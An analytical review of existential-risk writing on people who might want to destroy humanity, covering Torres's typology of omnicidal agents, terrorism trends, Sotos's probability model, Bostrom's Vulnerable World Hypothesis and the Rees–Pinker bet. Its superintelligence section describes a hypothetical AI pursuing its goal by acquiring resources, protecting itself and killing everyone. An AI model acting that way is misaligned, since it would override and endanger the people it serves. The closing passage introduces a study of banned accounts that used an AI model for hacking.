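Idiosyncratic actors have private grievances, and Torres thinks this type has the most potential members. The main example is Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who killed twelve students and a teacher at Columbine High School in 1999 before killing themselves. Torres believes they wanted revenge on bullies and would plausibly have pressed a button that would cause human extinction. Harris had written in his diary that he wanted to kill mankind.

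Torres offers Marvin Heemeyer as an example of the kind of idiosyncratic actor who might aim at collapse instead. Heemeyer was a welder who had a long zoning dispute with his Colorado town. In 2004 he spent more than two hours knocking down its buildings with an armoured bulldozer, then shot himself. Nobody else died. Torres asks what such a man would do if his grudge were against civilisation as a whole.

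Ecoterrorists may conclude that other species can recover only if people disappear. In 2010 James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington and demanded programmes telling people to stop having children. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone, which would cause extinction without killing anyone now alive. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted industrial society to collapse and people to return to pre-industrial life.

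Torres acknowledges that most environmental movements are peaceful, including the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which rejects both violence and coercion. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes less peaceful groups. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto compares humans to a virus and a cancer, and calls for removing them from the planet. RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. It would have failed the button test, because its plan needed survivors and a habitable planet.

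Religious terrorists are on the list because some of them care more about the next world than this one. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to start an apocalyptic war. Two years later, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in California, believing that a spacecraft would collect them. Torres found no notable group that combined Aum's willingness to kill outsiders on a huge scale with Heaven's Gate's willingness to die. Violent apocalyptic groups usually aim to destroy the present world so that a better one can replace it, with some of the faithful alive to see it.

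The Islamic State is harder to classify. The August paper describes it as an apocalyptic movement that expects a final battle at the Syrian town of Dabiq. But in December Torres wrote that using weapons of total destruction would interfere with its plan for Muslim control of the Middle East. When Turkish-backed rebels captured Dabiq in October 2016, the Islamic State put off the prophesied battle and kept fighting, so its wish to rule was a better guide to its behaviour than its apocalyptic beliefs.

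Rogue states want power and territory, which they would lose if humanity went extinct. Torres worries instead about a state taking over the world permanently. The example is an imaginary future in which North Korea has become the world government, not a historical case. Torres adds that a demagogue could seize control of a benevolent world government.

Such cases depend on a broad definition of catastrophe. In 2016 Torres measured stagnation partly by whether humanity could reach a "posthuman" state, in which technology extends human abilities beyond their natural limits. By that standard, religious law imposed on the whole world would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Readers who do not share this ideal may object to such a regime for other reasons, but they would remove several groups from the list of agents who threaten humanity's survival.

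The philosophers in the December article are negative utilitarians, who believe that morality consists of reducing suffering. R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to recommend painlessly destroying the human race, since nobody would be left to suffer. A person who acted on that recommendation would meet the button test without hating anyone.

### Superintelligence as the fifth type

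Most writers in 2016 treated superintelligence as a dangerous technology, like an engineered virus. Torres listed it with the human agents because it would make its own decisions. Classifying it as an agent shifts the main concern from who gets hold of it to what it wants. The classification also changes the agent–tool coupling, because a superintelligence could design and build its own tools.

A machine like the paperclip maker could be lethal without malice for two reasons. First, Torres defines intelligence as the ability to achieve one's ends, whatever those ends are, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. Second, many goals give a machine reasons to acquire resources and protect itself, a tendency called instrumental convergence.

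Giving a machine a kind-sounding goal would not necessarily make it safe. A machine told to eliminate human sadness could do so by killing everyone. It could also act before anyone understood what it was doing, since a mind a million times faster than a human brain would do a year of human thinking in about 31 seconds.

Torres also thinks a superintelligence could destroy humanity by mistake. Humans are the most intelligent animals, yet they caused climate change and mass extinction, so greater intelligence may not bring greater skill at avoiding errors. This comparison is weak because chimpanzees lack the power to cause climate change, so we can't infer anything about their judgement from the fact that they haven't. In December, Torres cited studies in which people with higher general intelligence had fewer accidents.

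The conclusion can still hold despite these objections if a more capable agent makes fewer mistakes but each one does more damage. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors, each a thousand times as harmful, does a hundred times as much harm. A friendly superintelligence could therefore be dangerous even if it were more careful than any human.

### Why Torres expected more of them

Environmental stress was the main reason. Torres expected climate change and the loss of species to cause food shortages, migration and political collapse, which would in turn lead to more wars, terrorism and private grievances. The main example was Syria, where a 2015 study by Colin Kelley and colleagues linked climate change to the drought before the civil war. The Islamic State became powerful during that war. In 2017 Jan Selby and colleagues re-examined the evidence and found little support for the claim that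 the drought had helped cause the war.

Torres relied on the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer to connect hardship with apocalyptic belief. Juergensmeyer argues that people are more likely to see a crisis as a cosmic struggle if it threatens their identity, if defeat is unthinkable to them, or if they can't solve it by ordinary human means. Torres expected environmental decline to create all three conditions. Rapid progress in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could create them too, by changing what people do for a living, how they are governed and what they think a human being is.

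Population growth was a simpler reason. If a fixed fraction of people become violent fanatics, a larger population will contain more of them. Torres used a projection of 9.3 billion people in 2050, compared with about 7.4 billion in 2016, which would mean about a quarter more fanatics. A new weapon could increase the number of people capable of mass murder by much more than that, and a modest fall in the fraction of fanatics would cancel the effect of population growth. Torres noted that there would be more "good guys" as well.

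The argument from religious demography used a 2015 Pew Research Center projection that the share of nonbelievers would shrink and that more than 60% of humanity would be Christian or Muslim by 2050. But Pew reported in 2025 that the religiously unaffiliated share of the world's population had grown by about one percentage point between 2010 and 2020.

Torres also cited surveys showing how common apocalyptic beliefs were. In 2010, 41% of Americans said Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and in 2012, 83% of people in Afghanistan expected the Mahdi, Islam's messianic figure, to appear in their lifetimes. These figures count against the argument as much as for it, because beliefs held by hundreds of millions of people can't by themselves explain why a few thousand become violent.

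Torres expected apocalyptic fervour in the Islamic world to rise around 2076, when the Islamic calendar reaches the year 1500. In 1979, around the start of the year 1400, insurgents who claimed to have the Mahdi with them seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca.

### Terrorism since 2016

Terrorism statistics are an imperfect test of these predictions because most terrorists do not want to destroy the world. Still, a large increase in apocalyptic movements or ecoterrorism should appear in them. The table compares the mid-2010s peaks with 2025, using figures from the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026).

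| Measure | Peak | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from terrorism worldwide | 10,882 (2015) | 5,582 |
| Countries with at least one death | 57 (2015) | 36 |
| Deaths in the West | 194 (2016) | 57 |
| Attacks in the West | 176 (2017) | 53 |

The worldwide death toll in 2025 was the lowest since the data began in 2007. Torres was writing just after the worst year in the series, so some decline was likely regardless of the long-term trend. The predictions were about "the coming decades", and one decade is too short to refute them, but the first ten years give them little support.

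War explains much of the pattern. Countries involved in a conflict accounted for 98% of terrorism deaths between 2007 and 2025. Deaths fell by about 96% in the Middle East and North Africa after 2015 and rose by 7% in sub-Saharan Africa, as the main insurgencies moved. Environmental stress may have contributed to some of these wars, but it did not decline in the Middle East as terrorism there fell.

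Four jihadist organisations caused 70% of deaths from terrorism in 2025: the Islamic State, JNIM in West Africa, the Pakistani Taliban and al-Shabaab in Somalia. This fits Torres's view that religious terrorism would remain important. It does not show that apocalyptic terrorism has grown, because these groups are fighting to control territory. As Torres argued, agents who want to rule people have a reason to keep them alive. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that jihadists in sub-Saharan Africa have reduced their attacks on civilians to win support in areas they have captured.

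Torres's claim that religious terrorism is unusually lethal is well supported. In the West since 2007, religious terrorism has accounted for just over a tenth of terrorist attacks but 527 of the 990 deaths. It has killed roughly ten times as many people per attack as other terrorism.

Terrorism deaths in the West rose from 15 in 2024 to 57 in 2025. Two jihadist attacks, in New Orleans and at Bondi Beach in Sydney, caused about half of the 2025 deaths, so the increase is weak evidence of a trend. Over a longer period, the share of Western attacks that investigators could connect to a specific group fell from 44% in 2007 to under 20% in 2025. Another 40% in 2025 had no known connection to any group or ideology. Investigators may simply lack information about some of those cases, but attackers also increasingly build their own justifications from contradictory beliefs. Over the past five years,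 people acting alone carried out 93% of the fatal attacks.

These lone attackers resemble Torres's idiosyncratic actors more than the other types. Torres was less confident in predicting growth for this type than for ecoterrorists and apocalyptic terrorists, but so far the prediction about idiosyncratic actors has been more accurate.

### Nihilistic violent extremism

In 2025 American prosecutors began using the label "nihilistic violent extremism" for some of these people. The FBI's definition, which the journalist Ken Klippenstein quotes in *Pre-Teen Terrorists*, describes a hatred of society and a desire to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. In Torres's terms, people who fit this definition seek collapse rather than extinction.

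In an essay for the Institute for Economics & Peace, the political scientist Julie Chernov Hwang describes the online networks behind much of this violence. Most recruits are under 25, and many are children. One network, 764, specialises in sexual extortion and in coercing children to harm themselves. Two others, Maniac Murder Cult and No Lives Matter, require members to commit and record violent crimes, and members gain status through cruelty. No Lives Matter claimed responsibility for a series of stabbings in Sweden in 2024, in which the suspect was 14.

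The number of cases has risen quickly. FBI director Kash Patel told the Senate in September 2025 that a "large chunk" of the bureau's 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations were of this kind, PolitiFact reported. He also said that arrests had increased by almost 500% that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in ‘nihilistic violent extremism’ arrests this year*. *Prosecuting 764*, a study of the federal charges by Rottweiler, Harms and colleagues, cites an open letter the FBI published in March 2026 about a sharp increase in 764's activity.

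These figures probably exaggerate the growth in people who want society to collapse. Arrests increase when police pay more attention, and a new label can cover cases that would previously have counted as child abuse or ordinary assault. A teenager who extorts other children for status may repeat slogans about the end of society without caring much whether it ends. Marc-André Argentino, who studies these networks, warns in *Beyond the Headlines* that nihilistic violent extremism is not another name for 764. He adds that his data lean towards the United States because court records elsewhere are hard to obtain.

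The causes also differ from those Torres predicted. Chernov Hwang describes recruiters who look for isolated or troubled children online and win their trust within days or even hours. Climate change and religious demography play no obvious part, though rapid technological change produced the internet that makes this recruitment possible.

Her essay also gives evidence that the desire to kill indiscriminately can spread from person to person, so one such agent makes others more likely. A young man who stabbed five people in Turkey had been in a chat group with nine other admirers of mass killers, and four of those nine carried out their own attacks within the following year.

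In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. His views were closer to those of the philosophers on Torres's list. He followed an ideology close to negative utilitarianism, which regards life as harmful because living things suffer. Two years earlier, Kallenborn and Ackerman had not found any violent group or individual that explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism. The bombing does not establish that a movement exists, but it is a real case of a motive that had previously existed mainly in philosophy papers.

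### Anecdotes, intent and capability

Torres chose a handful of people as examples because they were violent, and the button test is about what they would have done in a situation that never arose. Harris and Klebold might have pressed the button, but they might also have wanted an audience, which extinction would have removed. Torres anticipated the complaint that such cases are too anecdotal, and replied that when one person can destroy the world, the statistical outliers are exactly the people to study. That is a good reason to study them, but any forecast also needs an estimate of how many there are, which Torres's reply doesn't provide.

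Kallenborn and Ackerman reach the same conclusion about individuals without relying on particular cases. Among eight billion people, many of them suffering from mental illness or trauma, at least a few will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But Kallenborn and Ackerman think exterminating humanity would currently be much harder for one person than for a group, and a willing group is harder to form than a willing individual is to find. People join ordinary terrorist groups for many reasons, including family loyalty, romance and excitement, but few would help end the world for those reasons. A group would need a shared ideology that justified extermination, and only a few ideologies do.

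The need for accomplices is therefore an important protection. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the chance of terrorists causing extinction or a global collapse to be "extremely low" in the near to medium term, mainly because terrorists' ambitions have far exceeded their capabilities. That estimate would have to change if a technology gave one person the abilities of a group.

Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe how a group with modest abilities could contribute to a catastrophe. Terrorists could sabotage an effort to prevent one, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid, or cause so much disorder that governments neglected other dangers. In their view, both are unlikely to succeed because each requires a separate threat to humanity at the right moment.

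Even the best-known example of omnicidal intent is doubtful. At a Stanford conference in 2023, Torres argued that most people can't imagine deliberately exterminating humanity, but a few can and do. The account in SERI's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk* cites Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, as someone who sought to end all human life, but adds that he expected a faithful few to survive. Juergensmeyer, whose work Torres used to predict more apocalyptic movements, interviewed members of Aum after the subway attack and concluded that they wanted to survive a coming war and hold power in Japan afterwards. Aum is therefore weak evidence that groups want extinction, though it does show that a group can want death on an enormous scale.

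### Kemp's "Agents of Doom" and the 2023 reassessment

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to "secretive, unchecked, power" rather than to people who want to destroy the world. In an interview in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry as "agents of doom". He argues that only a few wealthy and powerful groups can produce these threats, so it is a mistake to blame humanity or human nature.

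None of Kemp's agents would choose to destroy the world. They endanger everyone while pursuing profit or military advantage, and some of them build the world-destroying technologies that Torres worries about. For now, the evidence on capability supports Kemp. The United States and Russia own almost 90% of the world's nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group has ever owned one. A list of powerful institutions therefore explains today's danger better than a list of individuals who want to kill everyone.

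The motives of individuals begin to matter if dangerous technology spreads, for example when a company develops a tool for profit and loses control of who uses it. Kemp's approach is more useful for identifying who creates a capability, but once that capability is widely available, Torres's is more useful for identifying who might use it deliberately.

Besides accepting that both are necessary, Torres's 2023 reassessment repairs part of the 2016 typology by separating what agents want to achieve from why they want it. Torres now distinguishes four aims:

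- killing a large part of the population
- destroying civilisation
- starting global violence or an apocalyptic war
- causing human extinction

This scheme handles the difficult cases better than the button test. Aum wanted an apocalyptic war, Kaczynski wanted to destroy civilisation, and the Gaia Liberation Front called for human extinction. Two environmentalists can have the same motive but different aims, and agents can share an aim without having anything else in common.

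Superintelligence belongs in both Torres's account and Kemp's, since Kemp's agents of doom include the big technology companies that are trying to build it.

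## 2017 to 2020: estimating the danger when many people hold powerful tools

Torres had argued that outliers matter most when one person can destroy the world, but did not estimate how many there are or how often one would act. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos put both quantities into a formula.

Sotos was trying to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. He suggested that any civilisation that wants to cure its diseases will develop biotechnology, which will give many individuals the power to destroy that civilisation, usually before it can settle other planets. The formula, however, applies to any weapon.

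### Sotos's model

The model has two inputs. N is the number of actors, whether people, groups or states, who each have the means to end civilisation. The other input, p, is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. (Sotos calls them E and P.) The calculation takes four steps:

1. The chance that one actor causes no catastrophe in a year is 1 − p.
2. If the actors behave independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N.
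3. Over T years, the chance of no catastrophe is (1 − p)^(NT).
4. When p is small, the average wait for a catastrophe is about 1/(Np) years, and the median wait is about 0.7/(Np) years.

Suppose that 10,000 people have such a weapon and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 1% a year, and the average wait for one is about 100 years. Over 75 years, roughly the rest of this century, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.999999 to the power of 750,000, or about 47%. A catastrophe by 2100 is therefore slightly more likely than not, even though each person is almost certain never to use the weapon.

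The table changes N or p by a factor of ten.

| N | p per year | Chance of catastrophe each year | Chance of none in 75 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 93% | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 93% | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 47% | 100 years |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.06% | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.06% | 10 years |

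Only the product of N and p matters, so giving the weapon to ten times as many people is as dangerous as making each holder ten times as likely to use it. A hundredfold increase in Np can change the result from probable safety to near-certain disaster, and the uncertainty about p is much larger than a factor of a hundred.

Sotos put N at about 2 for the world of his day, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to last a median of 1,000 more years, each leader's chance of ending it would have to be below 0.035% a year. To estimate a future N, he counted scientists. Between 2008 and 2015, about 1.5 million people wrote papers that the medical database PubMed files under "genetic techniques", and almost 180,000 of them wrote five or more. If a new discovery gave all 180,000 the means to end civilisation, the median time until one of them did so would be about 39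 years with p at one in ten million, and about 390 years with p at one in a hundred million.

Policymakers may care more about when the risk reaches 1%. With 10,000 actors and p at one in ten million, that takes ten years, which may not be long enough to develop a defence. Sotos also imagined hospitals employing a million people to engineer treatments for individual patients. If each of them could end civilisation, p would have to be under one in a billion to keep the risk below 1% per decade, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

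These figures are too broad for malicious agents alone, because Sotos's p includes every reason an actor might set off the weapon, including folly, bad design and hatred. He also allows for counting machines in N if they can set it off.

An earlier model, published by Joshua Cooper in 2013, gave a much longer survival time. Cooper assumed a population of ten billion, in which each person has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing something that kills about half the population. That implies about a thousand releases in the first year, yet humanity lasted 8,000 years on average in the model, probably because each release also kills potential attackers while the survivors keep having children. Sotos leaves out this effect by assuming that the first attack always ends civilisation.

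### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers a wider range of dangerous technologies, including weapons that destroy only one city at a time. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided drawing a black ball so far by luck.

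Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if glass, metal and a battery had been enough.

Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. A government ban on nuclear physics would have made physicists wonder about the reason, and foreign scientists would have made the same discovery independently. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, searched homes and executed people for possessing the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic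 version, while in the pessimistic one societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
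- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. This threshold is much less severe than extinction. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

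He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can devastate civilisation | Easy nuclear weapons |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain strong incentives to cause mass destruction | An arms race in which striking first is safe |
| 2b | A great many ordinary actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
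| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people who took normal care cause a disaster | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Only Type 1 requires malicious individuals. The other three could devastate the world even if nobody wanted that result, much like Kemp's agents of doom. Bostrom's example of a realistic Type 2a risk is a race to build superintelligence. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

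Type 1 is the N-and-p argument, except that the damage per attack can vary. If each attack destroys one city, hundreds of attackers must succeed before civilisation falls, so the weapon has to be very easy to use. If one release could kill billions, a weapon that takes a semi-skilled team of five people a year to make could still be a black ball. Bostrom thinks some group would probably succeed within a few years in that second case.

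### Why fewer destructive people might help little

In the worked example, halving p raises the chance of no catastrophe in 75 years from 47% to 69%. Bostrom is much less hopeful about reducing the number of people who want destruction. He estimates that halving this group, the "apocalyptic residual", would cut the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5% or 10%.

The difference comes from uncertainty about how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, since nobody knows whether a future black ball would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. Suppose the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, within a range of three to six orders of magnitude. Halving the residual lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so it changes the outcome in only 5–10% of cases. In the rest, there were already too few attackers to devastate civilisation,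 or there are still enough after the halving.

Bostrom's estimate depends on that wide range. If experts narrowed it and found that the number of willing attackers was close to the threshold, reducing that number would be much more valuable. He also expects screening to help in the early years of a dangerous technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it.

### Preventive policing and global governance

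Bostrom finds two other general remedies inadequate. Stopping all technological development would be a catastrophe, and almost impossible anyway. Differential technological development, his term for slowing the most dangerous technologies while speeding up defences, delays the danger but fails if destruction remains easier than protection. Deterrence also fails against people who are willing to be caught.

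That leaves preventive policing, which could stop nearly every attempt at mass destruction before it succeeded. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious, and the officers can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world at $140 per person per year would cost less than 1% of world economic output.

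Policing inside each country would not be enough if even one state refused to take part, since anyone planning a worldwide attack could work from there. States may also pose the danger themselves, as in Type 2a. Bostrom therefore thinks general protection also requires global governance strong enough to settle the most serious conflicts between states. In principle a dominant superpower could provide it, so this comes close to the singleton he had described earlier.

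He says little about the drawbacks because he thinks they are already well known, but those he lists are severe. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority punish every unusual opinion. A world government that fell to a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better one. The remedy reduces the chance that ordinary people succeed, but gives a very small group enormous power over everyone. Whether the total danger falls depends on the p of that small group, which is no easier to estimate than anyone else's.

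Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build a surveillance system after clear evidence of a black ball appeared, though waiting would avoid these drawbacks for now. Such a system takes years to build, but someone could use a dangerous discovery within days of its publication. He suggests building the capability early and leaving most of it unused, perhaps requiring several independent bodies to all consent before anyone can see the data. He admits that this would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", but says the risk might be worth taking, and that starting carefully in calm times might prevent people from building a worse system in a panic.

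The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that nobody had shown him a data series in which small groups become more destructive over time, whether with guns, germs, aircraft or computers. He also warned that unlikely, extreme cases are a poor basis for policy. Terrorism deaths since 2015 do not show such a trend. However, the urn argument predicts a sudden jump in danger when someone draws a black ball, not a smooth trend. This makes the hypothesis equally hard to refute or support with historical data.

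### Intent, competence and failed attempts

The quantity p combines the probabilities that an actor wants to cause a catastrophe, is able to, makes the attempt, avoids the police and succeeds. If one capable person in 10,000 decides in a given year to cause a catastrophe, one in ten of those makes a serious attempt, and one in ten attempts succeeds, p is one in a million. If each guess could be off by a factor of three in either direction, p could be anywhere from one in 27 million to one in 37,000.

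The competence required to make a bioweapon is a strong reason to think that Np is lower than a count of scientists implies. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its biological attacks killed nobody. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who gave nine factors that keep bioweapons rare. She concluded that such weapons are difficult to make and that AI might change this less in the near term than people suppose. Experiments have now measured uplift from AI, which is a separate question.

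Sotos partly anticipates this objection by defining N as the number of actors who could both obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. He acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms than write papers about genetic techniques. Some of the 180,000 scientists might therefore become capable actors, but counting them all in N exaggerates the present danger.

Intent and competence are not independent either. Most people who could learn to make a weapon never try, whereas someone determined to end civilisation might spend years learning how. Sotos points out that a single such person would make p irrelevant for everyone else. In one well-known case, the FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Expertise therefore doesn't exclude murderous intent, but five deaths are far below the scale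 of catastrophe in these models.

### When the actors are connected

Real actors influence each other, and how they do so changes the risk. Suppose the 10,000 people in the worked example belong to 1,000 groups of ten whose members always act together, and each group has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using the weapon. The chance of no catastrophe in 75 years rises from 47% to 93%, because there are only 1,000 independent decisions instead of 10,000. Many copies of one AI system would be an extreme case of actors linked in this way.

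Imitation adds to the danger only if civilisation survives the first attack. If a weapon destroys one city, its first use could inspire other attacks and turn a local disaster into a widespread one. Bostrom expects this because the first attack would show everyone that it could be done.

### Growth, defence and "sooner or later"

The model also keeps N and p constant, though nobody expects them to stay that way. If N in the worked example grew by 2% a year, the chance of no catastrophe in 75 years would fall from 47% to about 18%. If better defences instead reduced Np by 5% a year, it would rise to about 82%.

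Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a common version of the argument, a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that if many disturbed people can easily kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". He is right if N and p stay constant, because the chance of escaping disaster then shrinks towards zero over time. But if Np falls by 5% a year, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 82%. Whether disaster is inevitable therefore depends on whether protection keeps improving faster than dangerous capability spreads.

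Sotos doubts that it will. One defence may be enough against one weapon, but biotechnology could offer a long series of attacks that each need a different defence. Even an effective treatment helps only if leaders decide in time to use it and someone manufactures and distributes it, perhaps in billions of doses. These are good reasons to expect N to stay above zero, but not to expect it to stay constant, because a defence that stops only half of all attacks still halves the danger.

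### Estimating a probability from nothing

No one has ever used a civilisation-ending biological weapon, so there are no cases from which to calculate p. A record without attacks can still give an upper limit, because a standard statistical rule says that if nothing happens in n trials, the true probability is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Twenty years without an attack, with 10,000 capable people, would count as 200,000 trials and give a limit of 15 in a million. That is fifteen times the value in the worked example, and the same record would also be consistent with a p of zero. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 300 years without an attack, with the same number of people. The limit is even weaker for a weapon that kills everyone, because no one would be left to record an attack.

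Forecasters who are uncertain about p often put its average value into the formula, which gives too low a chance of survival. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that p is practically zero and a 10% chance that it is one in 100,000. The average is one in a million, which gives a 47% chance of no catastrophe in 75 years. The correct figure is about 90%, because there is danger only if p is the higher value. Sotos says that replacing his single value of p with a distribution would make survival less likely. That is true if the distribution represents differences between actors, but if it represents uncertainty about a value of p that all actors share, it makes survival more likely.

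The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that the two groups performed about equally well overall. These results don't show which group gave the more accurate estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100, for which one group's estimate was several times the other's.

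### The Rees–Pinker bet

In 2002 the astronomer Martin Rees predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings going to charity.

Rees's argument depended on many people having the capability. He expected thousands or even millions to have it by 2020, and worried about lone individuals with the mentality of people who write computer viruses. Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction and that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. In their joint account, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), Pinker adds that a single evil genius rarely achieves a technological feat, and that mishaps, defections and surveillance tend to ruin complex plots. Rees answers that even one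 success is too many if the damage spreads worldwide.

Then Covid-19 killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. But both men thought the question was too uncertain and agreed to wait.

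In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win the bet if at least two of eleven public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. A Metaculus (2020) forecasting question with this criterion resolved as "No", so Pinker won. The science writer Matt Ridley, who favours the laboratory explanation, had complained in *Wuhan wager* (2024) that most of the agencies had taken no position and that bureaucratic inertia would decide the bet.

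Neither man treated the result as an answer to the scientific question. Pinker told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so he won a bet that he thought he more likely than not deserved to lose. In a letter to the Spectator, *Betting men* (2024), Pinker explained that a bet needs a fixed criterion and deadline, whereas a scientist has to keep weighing all the evidence. A few weeks after the deadline, the CIA judged with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely. According to Fortune (2025), the agency had reanalysed existing intelligence and still considered both origins plausible. The CIA is not a public health agency, so an earlier announcement would not have changed the result. The argument was still going on in July 2026, when the release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries revived it, as Carlson (2026) reported in *Animal spillover?*

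Even an undisputed result would have been weak evidence about malicious agents. A laboratory leak would have supported Rees's wider concern, which included errors, without showing that anyone wanted a pandemic. A clear win for Pinker would have been weak evidence too. At the worked example's 1% yearly risk, someone betting against a catastrophe over four years would win 96% of the time. At a 10% yearly risk, they would still win about two times in three.

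### Thorstad's objections

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century at about one in thirty. In his series on exaggerated risks, Thorstad argued that Ord had not justified such a high figure and that most experts were deeply sceptical of it. Readers replied that Thorstad cited too few experts to show what most experts believe. They also pointed out that some of the experts' doubts were about attacks in the near future, while Ord was estimating the risk over a century in which the technology would improve.

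*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) addresses a separate question about the value of reducing such risks. Thorstad says that writers on the subject confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over all future periods, ignore the other dangers that would remain, and neglect how populations change.

The worked example shows why the first of these matters. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 0.004%. Removing all the danger for one year avoids that year's 1% risk but barely changes the chance of surviving all 1,000 years. Anyone who claims that preventing one attack has an enormous benefit because it would save all future generations must therefore explain why later attacks would not destroy those generations anyway.

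Ord's defenders can answer that the danger may be temporary. If defences or better institutions bring the yearly risk close to zero within a century or two, surviving until then secures a very long future. Some of them expect a singleton to reduce the risk this way. In that case, the value of preventing an attack now would depend on the same concentration of power that Bostrom lists among the drawbacks of his remedy.

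## 2025 and 2026: people who use AI to attack

A forecaster using the N-and-p model has to guess how many people could cause a catastrophe and how likely each is to do it. For years nobody had observed how AI affects either number. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies, government investigators and a researcher working in Nigeria began publishing observations of people who use AI to attack others.

These observations bear on three claims. The first is that AI might create more attackers, by enabling or encouraging people who would otherwise have done nothing. Counting attackers over time would show whether there are more of them. The second is that AI might make existing attackers more capable, which can be tested only by comparing what they do with AI to what the same people could have done without it. The third is that attacks might end in catastrophe more often. Nobody has yet caused a catastrophe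 with AI, so this claim has to be assessed by examining what prevented catastrophes in the past and whether AI removes that obstacle.

### The 832 banned accounts

Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which bans people who use its AI model Claude for hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger number of bans because Anthropic knew enough about each account to match its activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

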